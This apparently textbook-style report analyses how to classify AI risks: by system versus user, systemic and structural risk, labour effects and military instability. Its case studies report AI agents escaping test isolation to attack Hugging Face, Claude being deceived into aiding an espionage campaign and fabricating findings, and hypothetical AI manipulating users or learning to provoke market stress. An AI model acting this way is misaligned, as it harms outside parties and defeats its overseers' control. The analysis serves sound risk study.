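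|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No institution is mainly responsible | In the 2010 "flash crash", many firms' trading programs briefly wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect such a large effect on society | Hate speech that a company generated to train a filter leaks, and people use it to stir up hatred |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect and thought it would be good | An email assistant gets more approval when it makes users nervous, and a whole population grows distrustful |
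| 4. Willful indifference | The creators don't care enough about the harm to stop | A company ignores its staff's warnings because the harmful product is profitable |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals intend the harm | Someone adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponization | States intend the harm | Drones built to fight other drones kill people on a massive scale |

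Apart from the flash crash, the examples are fictional or hypothetical, but they show that the types don't match the two sources neatly. The email assistant is a clear case of harm from the system, because it learned something nobody wanted. But a type 2 harm can occur when a system works well. In another story, a chatbot sensibly advises stressed people to take some distance from their problems. So many friends receive this advice at once that groups of them leave their jobs and courses together.

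Type 4 accounts for the role of managers, which the two-question test misses. Under that test, a harmful product's effects would be traced to the system, since no user meant harm and nobody instructed the system to cause it. Critch and Russell trace them to managers who could have acted and didn't. The remedies Critch and Russell propose include audits and industry standards that a company can't ignore, as well as systems whose decisions people can interpret. A better-behaved model alone would not change the managers' incentives.

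The boundaries between types are not always clear. Critch and Russell mention Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that began posting hateful messages after users provoked it. They think it might belong to type 3 or perhaps type 5, depending on whether one blames its well-meant release or the users who corrupted it.

Amodei's essay has five categories, which he introduces with a thought experiment. Imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in a data centre in about 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries:

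- **Autonomy:** the country might have dangerous aims of its own.
- **Misuse for destruction:** individuals or small groups might rent its inhabitants to cause mass harm.
- **Misuse for seizing power:** a dictator or a company might use it to dominate everyone else.
- **Economic disruption:** it might put many people out of work and concentrate wealth, even if it were peaceful.
- **Indirect effects:** the speed of change might cause problems that nobody has foreseen.

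The first of Amodei's five categories covers harm from the AI system itself, and the second and third correspond closely to wide and concentrated power. The last two fit neither source, because they could happen even with obedient systems and well-meaning users.

The categories are more useful than the dates attached to them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that if progress continues at its present rate, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) points out that Amodei's record as a forecaster is mixed. Early in 2025, he expected AI to write up to 90% of code within six to nine months. That was roughly true at Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was 20% to 40%.

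Kahn also notes that the essay doubles as marketing, since Anthropic sells itself as the safety-minded company, though he doesn't think Amodei is insincere. A commercial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence about how large each risk is, but it has little bearing on whether the five categories are distinct.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real incidents are often harder to classify than invented examples. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations worldwide, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers had misled the model into treating the operation as legitimate security work.

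Honest users would not have attacked anyone, so the harm depended on misuse. The second question is harder because the answer depends on whose instructions the system was supposed to follow. The model caused harm by obeying the attackers who were using it, but it would have refused if it had perfectly followed the rules of its developer, Anthropic. The main source of the harm was the power AI gave to people, but a failure in the system's safeguards let them use it.

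Claude also hindered the attackers by sometimes exaggerating its findings or making them up, so they had to check its results. More reliable output normally improves safety, but here it would have made the attack more effective. A company that worked only on reliability would reduce the risk from the system itself but increase the risk from the power it gives people.

The case also doesn't fit the idea of an untrained person acting alone, since a state-linked group presumably had skilled people already. AI allowed them to attack more targets with less labour. Most of the details come from Anthropic alone, including the 80–90% figure, which is best read as a rough estimate.

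### The Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to isolate the agents, but some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

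Here the users were OpenAI staff, who wanted to measure a dangerous ability, not to attack Hugging Face. By both questions, the harm came from the system, because it occurred despite the users' good intentions and would not have occurred if the agents had stayed within the test.

It is less clear what kind of failure the breach was. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. If they treated a real company as part of the exercise, the breach was closer to a mistake. If they recognised that the company was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, it was closer to misalignment. Clearer limits might prevent such a mistake but would not stop an agent willing to ignore them.

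People also contributed, because OpenAI had set its agents to practise attacking computers and failed to keep them isolated. In the terms used for the hospital, the agents' behaviour was the hazard and the failed isolation exposed Hugging Face to it. If the isolation had worked, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody outside the test. Critch and Russell would probably call this type 2, because the effects were meant to stay inside the laboratory. It would be type 4 if managers had known the isolation was weak and carried on anyway.

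### Accident, misuse and blame

Many writers divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, which is close to the distinction between risks from the system and risks from the people using it. Krueger (2023) attacks this division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. He thinks "accident" suggests something unpredictable, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He thinks most of the risk falls between the two and comes from fairly ordinary people who accept some chance of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He calls this kind of risk structural and compares it to climate change.

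Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives an example of what can fall between the two labels. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his struggling company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping a host of 21st-century businesses going.

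Grace argues that this is misuse, because Bob knowingly chose it, and also misalignment, because the strange goals belong to the AI. For the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob, it may also have been an accident. Neither Bob nor the AI could have brought about the outcome alone, so the question of whose values caused it has no single answer.

The best reply to Krueger came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in the discussion below the post. Byrnes compares two disasters in which an AI system kills everyone, one where the people who switched it on wanted that to happen and one where they didn't. Newcomers often assume that any warning about extinction refers to the first kind, because villains are more familiar than systems that go wrong by themselves, so researchers worried about the second kind need a word for it.

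Byrnes also denied that calling something an "accident" clears anyone of blame. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is known as an accident, and the official inquiry assigned plenty of blame for it. Another commenter made the same point about the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still thought the word "accident" would lead people to conclude that developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

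Krueger and Byrnes disagree less than the title of the post suggests. Krueger objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two kinds of AI risk, and Byrnes agrees that there are others. For example, if two countries fought a war, both using AI, the war could kill everyone even if each system did what its generals wanted and neither country meant to destroy the world.

Byrnes seems right that it matters whether anyone intended the harm, because a developer can't stop a terrorist and an unexpected behaviour with the same measures. Krueger seems right that knowing whether harm was intended doesn't settle who should have prevented it. The Hugging Face breach was unintended, but we can infer very little from that about whether OpenAI took enough care. An inquiry would need to ask what its staff knew about the test's isolation, who could have stopped the test, and whether competition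 with other developers had made them reluctant to stop it.

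## When is an effect systemic, and how could AI harm a whole economy?

After the Hugging Face breach, investigators could name the agents that attacked, the company that ran them and the company they broke into. But when a graduate can't find a first job because a whole industry has begun to hire fewer beginners, no one can trace the harm to a particular AI system or employer. The harm is systemic because it comes from a change in how part of the economy works.

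"Systemic risk" also has several established meanings, and a risk can be systemic in one of them and not in another.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

In finance, a systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one institution spreads until the whole financial system fails. A bank that can't repay its loans weakens the banks that lent to it, and frightened customers may then withdraw their money from healthy banks too. The danger depends on connections as well as size, so a medium-sized bank that owes money to many other banks can be more dangerous than a large one that owes money to few.

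The EU AI Act defines systemic risk differently. Article 3(65) covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and must be able to spread through the businesses that build on a model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

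Bengio and colleagues call a risk systemic if it results from the widespread use of general-purpose AI. Grey and Segerie add the condition that no single actor intended the threat. That would exclude a saboteur's attack that spread from bank to bank, which a financial regulator would call systemic.

| Case | In finance | In the EU AI Act | For Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit-scoring software fails, and the losses spread to other banks | Systemic | Not systemic, because the software isn't general-purpose AI | Outside their scope |
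| A terrorist uses a leading AI model to help make a virus | Not systemic in itself | Systemic | Malicious use |
| Companies everywhere use general-purpose AI instead of hiring junior writers | Not systemic in itself | Possibly systemic, if the harm to society is large enough | Systemic |

The conflict became more practical in July 2025, when the EU published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

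The Code and Bengio and colleagues discuss much the same AI models, but their lists of systemic risks do not overlap. Bengio and colleagues class all four of the Code's systemic risks as malicious use or malfunctions. They call two other risks systemic, those to the labour market and to human autonomy, and the Code names neither.

The Act is broader than those four risks. Its Recital 110, which explains the definition, also mentions discrimination, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city, and the Code tells companies to look for further risks. The short list probably reflects what a developer can do. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people design weapons, but not whether it will leave junior accountants without work, because that depends on thousands of employers. A minister told that a company has assessed its systemic risks therefore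 shouldn't assume that the assessment covered jobs.

### A taxonomy built on the EU's meaning

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the EU's definition and reviewed the academic literature on such risks. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check thoroughly. The final analysis included 86 of these.

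From these they drew 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. The categories include loss of control, warfare, discrimination, the economy, the environment, concentration of power and harm to animals. The sources range from biased training data to terrorists' access to AI. One source is "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many organisations depend on the same few models that a single fault can affect them all.

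The list is useful for finding risks, but it is broad partly because of how Uuk and colleagues searched. They looked for phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk", so a paper on human extinction could enter the collection even if it never used the word "systemic". Some of the 50 sources of risk also overlap heavily, such as "objectives misaligned with human intentions" and "indifference to human values".

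Uuk and colleagues describe their list of systemic risks as a first version based on a rapid review, and they don't judge how plausible any of the risks are. They conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event. That description fits the slow loss of entry-level jobs well, but not a bank run or the release of an engineered virus.

The two definitions suit different purposes, and readers have to check which one a document uses. They don't come from rival groups of researchers, since Carina Prunkl worked on this taxonomy and was later one of the two lead writers of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

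### Why a shared model is different from a hundred separate ones

The financial meaning of "systemic" is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose 100 banks each use their own AI model to decide whom to lend to, and each model has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that causes its bank to fail. If the mistakes are independent, one bank fails per year on average.

The chance of exactly ten failures in a year is the number of ways to choose ten banks from 100, multiplied by 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰. This comes to about 7 in 100 million. Adding the chance of eleven or more failures brings the total to about 8 in 100 million.

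Now suppose all the banks use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake. The expected number of failures is still one a year, because a 1% chance of 100 failures averages out at one. But the chance of ten or more failures is now 1%, about 130,000 times as high as before. The third arrangement in the table has ten models, each serving ten banks.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more | Chance of 50 or more |
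|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 1 | 63% | About 8 in 100 million | Practically zero |
| Ten models with ten banks each | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | About 2 in 100 million |
| One model for all 100 banks | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The single model looks safest in most years. A regulator who watched it for ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the banks had become more careful.

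Having more model suppliers doesn't reduce every danger, however. With ten models instead of one, a year with at least ten bank failures is more likely, but a year in which half the banks fail is almost impossible. A government that can afford to rescue ten banks but not fifty should therefore prefer ten models.

Each bank may still have a good reason to choose the shared model. Suppose it is ten times as reliable as any model a bank could build itself, so that its yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%. The expected number of failures falls to one every ten years. But the chance of ten or more failures in a year is 0.1%, which is still about 13,000 times as high as with 100 separate models. Each bank would be safer after switching, even though the switch as a whole would make a collapse of the entire system more likely.

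Real banks fall between these cases. Two banks with the same model may feed it different data, and one may have staff who catch its mistakes. Banks with different models are never fully independent, since a recession hurts all of them.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. AI did not cause this failure of shared software, and the affected companies had little in common except a supplier.

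### How trading models could amplify a fall in prices

A shared model can also cause trouble without making a mistake. Suppose an investment fund buys $100 million in shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million it borrowed. Its rules limit its holdings to five times its own money. If share prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $15 million. It may now hold only $75 million in shares, so it has to sell $20 million worth.

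One fund can sell its shares without much effect on prices. If a hundred funds follow models that recommend selling the same shares at the same time, their sales push prices down further and force another round of selling, even though each model's advice may have been sensible for its own user.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that firms could take similar positions and then make a shock worse by reacting in the same way. It also warns that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, which would be misalignment as well as a systemic risk.

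In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, about a third of UK firms' uses of AI came from third parties. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named. But only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so people could still have stopped many bad decisions if they noticed in time.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, described a similar dependence in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). It was concerned about heavy reliance on a few suppliers of models, specialised chips and cloud computing when alternatives are scarce. It also found that most regulators were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data, so they can't yet put real numbers into a calculation like the one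 about the 100 banks.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. In such a test, a regulator might tell banks to imagine a three-day failure at a major model supplier and check which services would stop. This seems a sensible way to find shared dependencies before an accident exposes them, though it would reveal only those that somebody thought to include.

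Investment in AI is a separate financial danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Companies would have to raise about half of it from outside, mostly by borrowing. If AI earned less than investors expected, share prices could fall sharply and some borrowers might default. These losses would hurt the economy even if every AI system worked and nobody misused one.

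### What has happened to jobs

An AI boom that ended in disappointment would hurt investors and lenders first. If AI instead succeeds at most paid work, the larger danger may be to workers.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks or help with them, so an exposed job won't necessarily disappear. Suppose an agency's ten translators produce 1,000 pages a week, and AI lets each translate 125 pages instead of 100. The agency then needs only eight translators if customers still want 1,000 pages, but more than eleven if lower prices raise demand to 1,400.

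The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more people but lowers its pay, while automating the simple parts raises pay but reduces the number of workers. Beginners usually do the simple parts, so they could lose out even in an occupation whose average pay is rising.

By the end of 2025, national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no connection between AI and overall employment, but narrower studies found losses. On one freelancing platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

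In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This figure measures the gap between the two groups, not how far employment fell. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11%.

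Wu (2026), however, found no spike in unemployment among graduates. Both findings can be right, because unemployment statistics count only people who have no job and are looking for one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 graduates would normally enter highly exposed occupations, and that 19 of those 100 now can't. If 15 of the 19 take other work or go back to university, only four become unemployed. Graduate unemployment rises by 0.4 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among the usual fluctuations. The other 15 may still have lower pay or less interesting work than they trained for.

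There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- AI may be doing work that employers used to give to beginners, while experienced workers know things that are harder to automate.
- Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Programming is highly exposed to AI, so their cutbacks could look like an effect of AI.
- US interest rates began to rise in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages companies from hiring.
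- Employers may be putting off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not it can do it yet.

In an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap when they compared workers within the same company. That weakens any explanation that applies equally to everyone in a company, as higher interest rates might. It doesn't rule out overhiring during the pandemic, because a company could have hired too many programmers but not too many receptionists.

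AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody has established how much. The evidence points to difficulty for a particular group of young workers rather than a general loss of jobs. It is also a weak guide to how more capable systems will affect employment, because employment figures lag behind both new models and companies' decisions to use them.

Even a loss confined to beginners could grow into a wider problem. Today's junior accountants would be the senior accountants of 2036. A firm that stops training juniors saves money and can still recruit experienced staff from its competitors. If every firm does the same, there will eventually be too few experienced accountants to recruit.

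### Can workers gain from a smaller share?

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents evidence that a falling labour share can raise workers' wages. It estimates that the labour share in each of twelve industrialised economies is above the level at which wages would be highest.

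A textbook model shows how this could happen. If *k* is capital per worker and *s* is the labour share, output per worker is *k*¹⁻ˢ and the wage is *s* × *k*¹⁻ˢ. The table uses *k* = 10.

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage | Income of capital owners, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

When the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers get a smaller part of a much larger output, and the wage rises by about 5%. By the time the share reaches 10%, output has more than tripled from its starting level, but the wage has fallen to about half of where it began. Automation could therefore be good for workers when it is moderate but very bad for them when it is nearly complete, without any sudden change in how the economy works.

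The result in *Resolving the automation paradox* depends on competition between companies. If the labour share falls because a few companies have gained the power to set prices, wages fall. The paper also warns of political dangers when workers own little of the capital, as in mineral-rich countries, where a small elite often controls both the wealth and the government.

### Would institutions still respond to people they no longer need?

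Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop that political danger into an argument about the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
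3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. People could permanently lose control of their future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

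People have some influence over their government without trying, because it depends on their work. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it nearly 6% of a year's revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies paid most of the tax and wages provided only 10%, the same strike would cost less than 1%. Everyone would still have a vote, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring voters between elections. A government that uses AI for policing also has less reason to worry that its officers will refuse an unpopular order.

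Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to reinforce one another. Companies grown rich from AI could pay for lobbying that keeps regulation weak. AI systems could also produce most of the news and entertainment that people see, and so affect whether people object. Unlike a coup, this process doesn't have to be planned. It also doesn't need a final shock, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe does.

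*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the most detailed replies, begins by arguing that people who no longer earn wages could still own shares, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn something, governments could tax it heavily and give the proceeds to people. On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful while humanity as a whole stayed in charge.

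Ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no other income if they stop. Formal rights can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. The comparison has limits, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, which looks more like an open takeover than a gradual one.

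*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that the argument depends on misalignment. Honest, highly capable AI advisers would warn presidents and company heads that they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of these leaders to agree on a way to prevent it. The post considers a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure is a guess from rough notes written after a couple of days' thought, not an estimate from data.

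This objection is weak because it assumes that a warning would be enough. A leader might accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for life and left the consequences to his successors. Leaders who refused could fall behind rivals who accepted. It is also unclear whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge might end up signing whatever it recommended.

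The objection succeeds against the claim that every human would lose power, which needs several further assumptions. It is much weaker against the claim that most people would. If a few thousand owners and officials kept all the influence, billions of others would have lost theirs, and the post's author agrees that this is a real risk.

Jedlička, who criticises such scenarios for leaving out resistance, also points out that people react to what they expect, not only to what has happened. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the social order that happens before extremely advanced AI exists, because people expect such AI. These expectations could lead voters to demand limits on AI while they still have influence. The expectations could also do damage, for example if employers stop training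 beginners because they assume AI will soon replace those workers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work until the problem is easier to understand, because the process would be gradual. That would be reasonable if people kept the same power to respond. But according to the theory of gradual disempowerment, they lose some of that power at every stage, so by the time they know how best to respond, they might no longer be able to insist on it.

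*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, recommends passing such a tax early for this reason. It compares a state funded by AI taxes with "rentier states", which are funded mostly by income from resources such as oil and so depend little on their citizens' work. But it goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend much of their oil money on public services and government jobs. They better support the narrower worry that a state can provide for its citizens without giving them much say.

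A tax on AI could fund an income for people without work, but it would not by itself make the government need them. Norway has large oil revenues and remains one of the world's most stable democracies. But it was already a democracy when oil companies made their first major discovery there in 1969, so voters had firm control of the government before the money arrived.

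## How can AI weaken security when no one misuses it and no system fails?

Competition can change economies and relations between armed states in ways that no company or government intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of European railways before the First World War. Armies planned to mobilise by train, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to call up its whole army quickly or not at all. A government that feared an attack could not risk waiting, and its defensive preparations looked to its neighbours like preparations for war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, so the example is more an illustration than proof.

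Structural risk arises because a technology changes the incentives and options of competing actors, without any misuse or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call looking at risk this way a structural perspective. Structural risk is narrower than systemic risk, which can also come from a fault in software that many organisations share.

### One crash from three perspectives

In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

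| Perspective | Question | Answer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Why did the car behave in a way nobody intended? | It did not brake for her | Better software and testing |
| Misuse | Who used the car irresponsibly? | The safety driver was looking away from the road, and engineers had switched off the emergency brake | Penalties for drivers and engineers |
| Structure | What made the dangerous choices attractive? | The engineers were under pressure to make the car look good | Safety rules and liability that apply to every company |

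Investigators found that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the engineers had disabled emergency braking because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

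Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If so, the accident or misuse perspective is enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

In the Uber case, whether one person could have prevented the harm can depend on whether we consider only this crash or the whole industry. One engineer who left the brake on would probably have saved this woman's life, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure, and so would engineers at other companies. The structural explanation doesn't excuse anyone. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a court can punish a driver while legislators change the rules for the industry.

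In this case competition made an AI system more dangerous. AI can also make competition more dangerous, as the railways may have done. Four of the ways it could do this concern military security.

### Better sensors and nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. AI could help a rival find them by combining satellite images, sonar and radio signals faster than human analysts can. A country that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike even earlier, which could start a war even if neither side uses AI weapons.

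Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea. If a rival has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If better sensors raise the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 35%. The country's ability to retaliate can therefore look secure for a long time and then become insecure quickly. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a new detection method might expose all the submarines at once, and a new way of hiding might protect them all again.

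Governments' fear of losing the ability to retaliate is well documented. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would stay confident that its missiles could get through. But the claim that AI will make hidden missiles easy to find is conjecture, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible it is. Past experience suggests that finding them is hard. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but so have ways of hiding from them.

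### Decisions at machine speed

Commanders on both sides may want a person to approve every strike. But if one side's system responds in two seconds and the other side waits thirty seconds for approval, the slower side may lose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If each side reasons this way and expects the other to go first, both may stop requiring human approval. They would then have less time to correct a mistake, without either side having gained an advantage.

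People have prevented disasters when they had time to question a warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged within minutes that it was a false alarm. An automatic response would have left no time for that judgement. The false alarm was a system failure, but its danger depended on how long people had to question it.

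Puscas, in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a brief for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discusses the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 and killed three people. She writes that the system did not fail technically, and blames operators' excessive trust and badly designed interfaces. That understates the system's role, since it had mistaken the aircraft for enemy missiles. But the case is good evidence that a human operator may be little protection when there are only seconds to decide.

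War games offer some further evidence. In one that the American research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because the game involved only a few experts in one imagined crisis, it does not show how likely such a crisis is. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That result reflects the behaviour of those models more than the pressure of competition, so it is better evidence of a malfunction than of structural risk.

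Puscas expects AI to enter nuclear command slowly, because officials don't consider it predictable enough. She thinks early warning is a more likely use. Even there, a system with no authority to fire could give leaders a false picture of an adversary and lead them to raise the alert level.

Financial markets already operate at machine speed. During the 2010 flash crash, an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, which helped prices recover. Two armies in a crisis have no equivalent body that could order such a pause.

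### Guessing what a rival can do

Governments can count a rival's missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how capable the rival's AI models are or whether its army has copied one onto thousands of machines. A government that doesn't know what its rival has may prepare for the worst, and the rival then sees those preparations and does the same.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs indicated that it had only a handful, but the United States had already expanded its own missile programmes. The episode is good evidence that uncertainty can drive an arms race and that better information can correct the mistake, though not always in time.

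AI capabilities are hard to judge. Even with access to leading models, AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range. A foreign defence ministry without that access would have to guess from much less evidence.

AI tools may also make governments more likely to misjudge each other's intentions. Public material typically makes up 80–90% of intelligence work in many countries, according to Puscas, and language models can summarise it quickly, though not always correctly. If an analyst's summary wrongly describes a routine exercise as preparation for an attack, a government might respond with a step it considers minor but its adversary considers unacceptable. Puscas adds that fabricated videos could make pre-emptive attacks more likely. These warnings are plausible, but she doesn't identify a crisis in which AI had this effect.

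### Whether attack or defence gains more

If attacking is easier than defending, even peaceful states have reason to strike first or stay ready to. They may only need to believe that attack is easier. Many generals believed this before 1914 and had already based their war plans on it when trenches and machine guns proved them wrong.

In cyberspace, defence and attack can also look alike. A state that wants warning of an attack may break into its rival's networks to see what the rival is planning. It could later use the same access for sabotage, and the rival can't tell which purpose the intruder has. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. If AI made intrusion easier, both sides would have more reason to break in early.

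AISI's tests show that AI has improved at attacking computers, but defenders can use the same skill. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The figure comes from the company and doesn't show how serious the problems were. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

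The balance between attack and defence will depend partly on how quickly people can fix the flaws AI finds. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in some hospital software and the supplier fixes 50 a day, finishing in 20 days. That is fast enough if attackers won't have a similar model for four months. But a hospital that installs updates once a year could remain exposed for months after they get one. Defence may therefore become easier for well-run organisations and harder for the rest.

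Nobody has established whether AI will favour attack overall, in cyberspace or on the battlefield. Puscas notes that if AI gave one side's conventional forces a large advantage, a state facing them might feel justified in using nuclear weapons.

### A game in which both sides choose haste

A simple game shows how two developers, or two countries, can race even though both would prefer not to. Suppose A and B each choose caution or haste in developing AI, and being first is worth 100 points. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one is hasty, it has a 90% chance. But each one that is hasty adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200 points.

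If both are cautious, each can expect 0.5 × 100, or 50 points. If only A is hasty, A can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70 points, and B can expect 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or −10. If both are hasty, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 10.

| | B is cautious | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −10, B gets 70 |
| A is hasty | A gets 70, B gets −10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

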